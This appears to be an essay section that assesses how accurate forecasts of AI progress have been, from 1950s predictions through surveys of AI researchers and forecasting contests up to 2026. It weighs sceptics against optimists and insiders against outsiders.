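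Another problem, Armstrong and colleagues warn, is that people unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right, so one should look only at what a forecaster wrote at the time. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find nothing similar from McCarthy before 1977, and no sign of Minsky agreeing before 1981. In 1967 Minsky had expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be mostly solved within a generation. Forecasters can also be poor judges of their own results. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

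Admirers can also make a forecast look correct by reading it more narrowly. Muehlhauser thinks that when Dreyfus said "digital computer" he often meant a digital computer running symbolic AI, and that his criticisms were largely correct. Taken literally, many of Dreyfus's sentences about digital computers are false. Armstrong and colleagues advise readers to look for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, without weakening arguments they like or stretching arguments they dislike. Two honest readers can follow this sensible advice and still judge Dreyfus very differently.

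### What ten years of failure show

One success would refute the claim that machines will never do something. Failures can't prove the claim, but they can support it. The example below shows how much, using illustrative numbers for three hypotheses about a single AI goal.

- **Never:** no machine will ever reach the goal.
- **Slow:** each year that the goal is still open, there is a 2.5% chance that somebody reaches it.
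- **Fast:** each year there is a 20% chance. This makes success within ten years 89% likely, which is about as confident as Simon sounded in 1957.

Now suppose that ten years pass without success. The probability of this is 1 if "never" is true. For the others it is

slow: 0.975^10 ≈ 0.78
fast: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

The ratio between two of these figures measures how strongly the failure favours one hypothesis over the other. The failure favours "never" over "fast" by 1 to 0.11, or about 9 to 1, but it favours "never" over "slow" by only 1 to 0.78, or about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

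Someone who first thought the three hypotheses equally likely should now give "never" 53%, "slow" 41% and "fast" 6%. "Never" has risen a lot, but mainly because "fast" has fallen so far, and "slow" has risen too. About 88 years of failure would count against "slow" as heavily as ten years count against "fast".

Even this favours "never" too much, because it assumes a constant chance of success. In computing the chance probably rises, since machines get faster and researchers learn from their failures. Suppose that the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years. The probability of failing for ten years is then 98.5%, and for thirty years it is still 73%. By the forty-first year, however, the yearly chance of success is about 26%. Under this hypothesis, we should expect a long record of failure shortly before success becomes likely.

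A correct forecast of failure is good evidence against the optimist's timetable, but only weak evidence for a permanent limit. Such forecasts are also easy to get right. If a machine first reaches some goal in the thirtieth year, a sceptic who predicted failure every year was right 29 times out of 30.

Something like this happens in real forecasting contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests about world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. They also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Sceptics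 deserve credit for foresight only to the extent that they do better than such rules.

### Forecasts of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012

People often argue that AI researchers have always promised too much and are probably doing so again. Testing this requires a large collection of forecasts, not just the famous ones. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, searched for predictions published between 1950 and 2012 and found 257. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability.

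Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the dates were little better than random guesses. The dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years, and forecasters showed no sign of converging. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away, a tendency shared by experts and non-experts.

The paper also reported that experts' forecasts didn't differ from other people's. This finding is unreliable because it came from a spreadsheet mistake, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Sotala, a co-author of the paper, confirmed the mistake in a 2016 post of the same title. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can, expected it to arrive much sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about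 five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty between the least optimistic. People outside the field expected it later still.

The corrected spreadsheet shows that the experts were more optimistic, but not that they were more accurate, since nobody in 2012 knew when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers three explanations. The researchers may know something that others don't. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. Or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. All three would produce much the same pattern of dates, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

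A deeper problem is that the collection isn't a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a version of it and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Researchers who thought human-level AI was far away had little reason to publish a date, so a search for published dates mostly finds optimists.

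Even the failed forecasts in the collection are easy to misread. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that they are mostly early forecasts with short deadlines. If half of all forecasters in 1960 had said "in 20 years" and the other half "in 80 years", only the first half could have failed by 2012. Armstrong and colleagues saw little difference between the forecasts that had already failed and those whose dates lay ahead. Given the bias towards short deadlines among the failed forecasts, this similarity probably means that early and late forecasts differed, rather than that newer forecasts were no better.

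Muehlhauser went back to the original texts and concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the next couple of decades, and the collection contains only three dated forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. At its height in 1984, senior AI researchers held a panel discussion to warn their colleagues about exaggerated hopes, and they introduced the term "AI winter". The claim that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines is therefore based largely on one period and a small number of people in it.

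One of those people was the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1962 he guessed that a machine would set off an explosive growth in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

### Which way have recent forecasts been wrong?

Forecasts from the past decade are easier to score, because researchers have asked many people the same precise questions. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would pass 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median answers with events up to early 2023. The researchers were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. They correctly expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023. They also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans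 by about 2021 and to win at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it had done neither.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT passed five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, though a program had already beaten champions in 2019.

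Alexander suspects that many people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and give the same number whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone did move three years further into the future. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every *occupation*, they said 2138. In October 2023, after ChatGPT, Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers the first question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the answer as 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Opinions that shift this easily can't rest on a detailed model of how AI will develop.

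Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The domain experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Over four AI questions, including this one, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error about AI, because the same people were too optimistic about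 green technology. They had expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the plants actually did.

Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who thought human-level AI was close. The table shows what they expected for the end of 2025.

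| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

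These forecasters expected much faster progress than most people did, and their benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate. But they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would worry.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public has mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, according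 to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Three days before that survey ended, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and those in 2022 said 2037. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, with Claude in November 2026. The institute's panel was closer. In Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve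 such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, although few of the experts can have expected one so soon.

Todd thinks such errors arise partly because forecasters misunderstand how scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect it to rise from 10% to only 12%. This explains why people keep underestimating progress on a benchmark while its scores are low. The explanation doesn't apply near the top of the scale, since a score of 60% can't double.

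### Recent sceptics and recent optimists

A few sceptical claims about AI were specific enough to test within months. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger discussed this disagreement in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that October, when they released a new version of a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

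The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the scores of several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which people worked largely alone. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute says its comparison gets less reliable with time.

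A contest against live human opponents answers most of this objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking, so the best human forecasters may be slightly ahead. Even so, Cowen's estimate now looks far better than Silver's.

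In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fifteen months later, OpenAI published its solutions to hundreds of open problems. Marcus was wrong about this specific prediction, though one remark is not a fair sample of his forecasts.

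Optimists have also made inaccurate forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing people at everything. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At 80% of the expected speed, an event expected after 20 months would take 25. The error is small so far, but the scenario's most dramatic events, which are the hardest to forecast, still lie ahead.

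Todd's survey of the 18 months to October 2026 found that the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months took between six and 18. Proportionally, their error was not so different from Simon's, who predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years when it took forty. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he may be inclined to see progress as fast. But he lists his own errors, including a revenue forecast that may turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

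### Insiders and outsiders

Whether experts deserve more trust than outsiders depends on the task. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. A chess player gets this feedback after every game, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for it and make only one or two such forecasts in a career. Armstrong and colleagues also say that progress is much harder to predict when it needs new ideas than when it needs only money and hard work. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody in 2014 could have said when someone would prove it.

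This is a good reason to doubt an insider's date, but it gives outsiders no advantage, because they get even less feedback. Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging an outsider's prediction as if someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had made it, so that only the argument counts. Dreyfus's 1965 paper was worth reading by this test, despite his lack of expertise, but Muehlhauser thought Taube's book was not. He found that Taube relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel without explaining why it should limit machines but not brains. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Taube's doubts about the machines of his time were still correct, so a correct forecast can come from a bad argument.

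Some insiders were sceptics, so the contrast between optimistic insiders and sceptical outsiders is partly an illusion. In 1961 John Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, lectured on their limits. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "How long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who had helped organize the Dartmouth workshop, called Pierce's position "very sound" and placed himself only slightly closer to the optimists.

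Muehlhauser asked himself whom he would have believed at the time. He thinks that with less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their forecasts. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, because he already knew the outcome when he read everything.

Modern results don't favour outsiders either. Across all 38 questions in the 2022 contest, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, but on AI the superforecasters did clearly worse. They were skilled at predicting elections and wars, where things usually stay much the same, and this may have led them to expect too little change in AI. They seem to have learned from this, since in the spring of 2026 the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, three years earlier than the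 median expert did.

### From a good diagnosis to a good forecast

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus explained why the programs of their day would fail, and much of their explanation was right. This deserves more credit than just saying "not yet", because a specific explanation could easily have been wrong. If handwritten rules had been enough for translation, Bar-Hillel would have been proved wrong within a few years.

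But a diagnosis applies only to a particular method, so a forecast also requires an estimate of how long people will keep using it. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic is certainly right that existing methods will fail, and that each year there is a 10% chance that somebody finds one that works. The chance that the goal is still unreached is then 0.9², or 81%, after two years and 0.9^20, or about 12%, after 20. The same correct diagnosis therefore supports a two-year forecast of failure but not a 20-year one.

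Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, saw this happen to his own diagnosis within a year. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He suspected they were the wrong tool because they didn't seem able to produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says he was probably right at the time, but that models which solve open problems in mathematics clearly don't have this weakness. Todd made a similar mistake. He expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

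There is little evidence that accuracy about the near future carries over to the distant future. In the 2022 contest, people's scores on the questions that now have answers had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the next 80 years. The best short-term forecasters therefore don't share a long-term view that others could adopt. We can't yet tell whether short-term skill helps with long-term forecasts, because nobody knows whose long-term views are right.

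A diagnosis can apply to future methods if its premises don't depend on the present one. Bar-Hillel's warning about fluent mistakes met this condition, but in his argument about the universal encyclopedia he assumed that people would have to write it. A reader in 1960 could have found that assumption, but guessing when it would stop holding would have been much harder.

Shannon handled this problem better than most. In 1963 he wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells was important work "with a long-range future", but he expected no spectacular results from it for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. Backpropagation became popular 23 years later. Shannon gave his forecast a time limit, named a condition that would change it, and didn't treat the weakness of existing networks as permanent.
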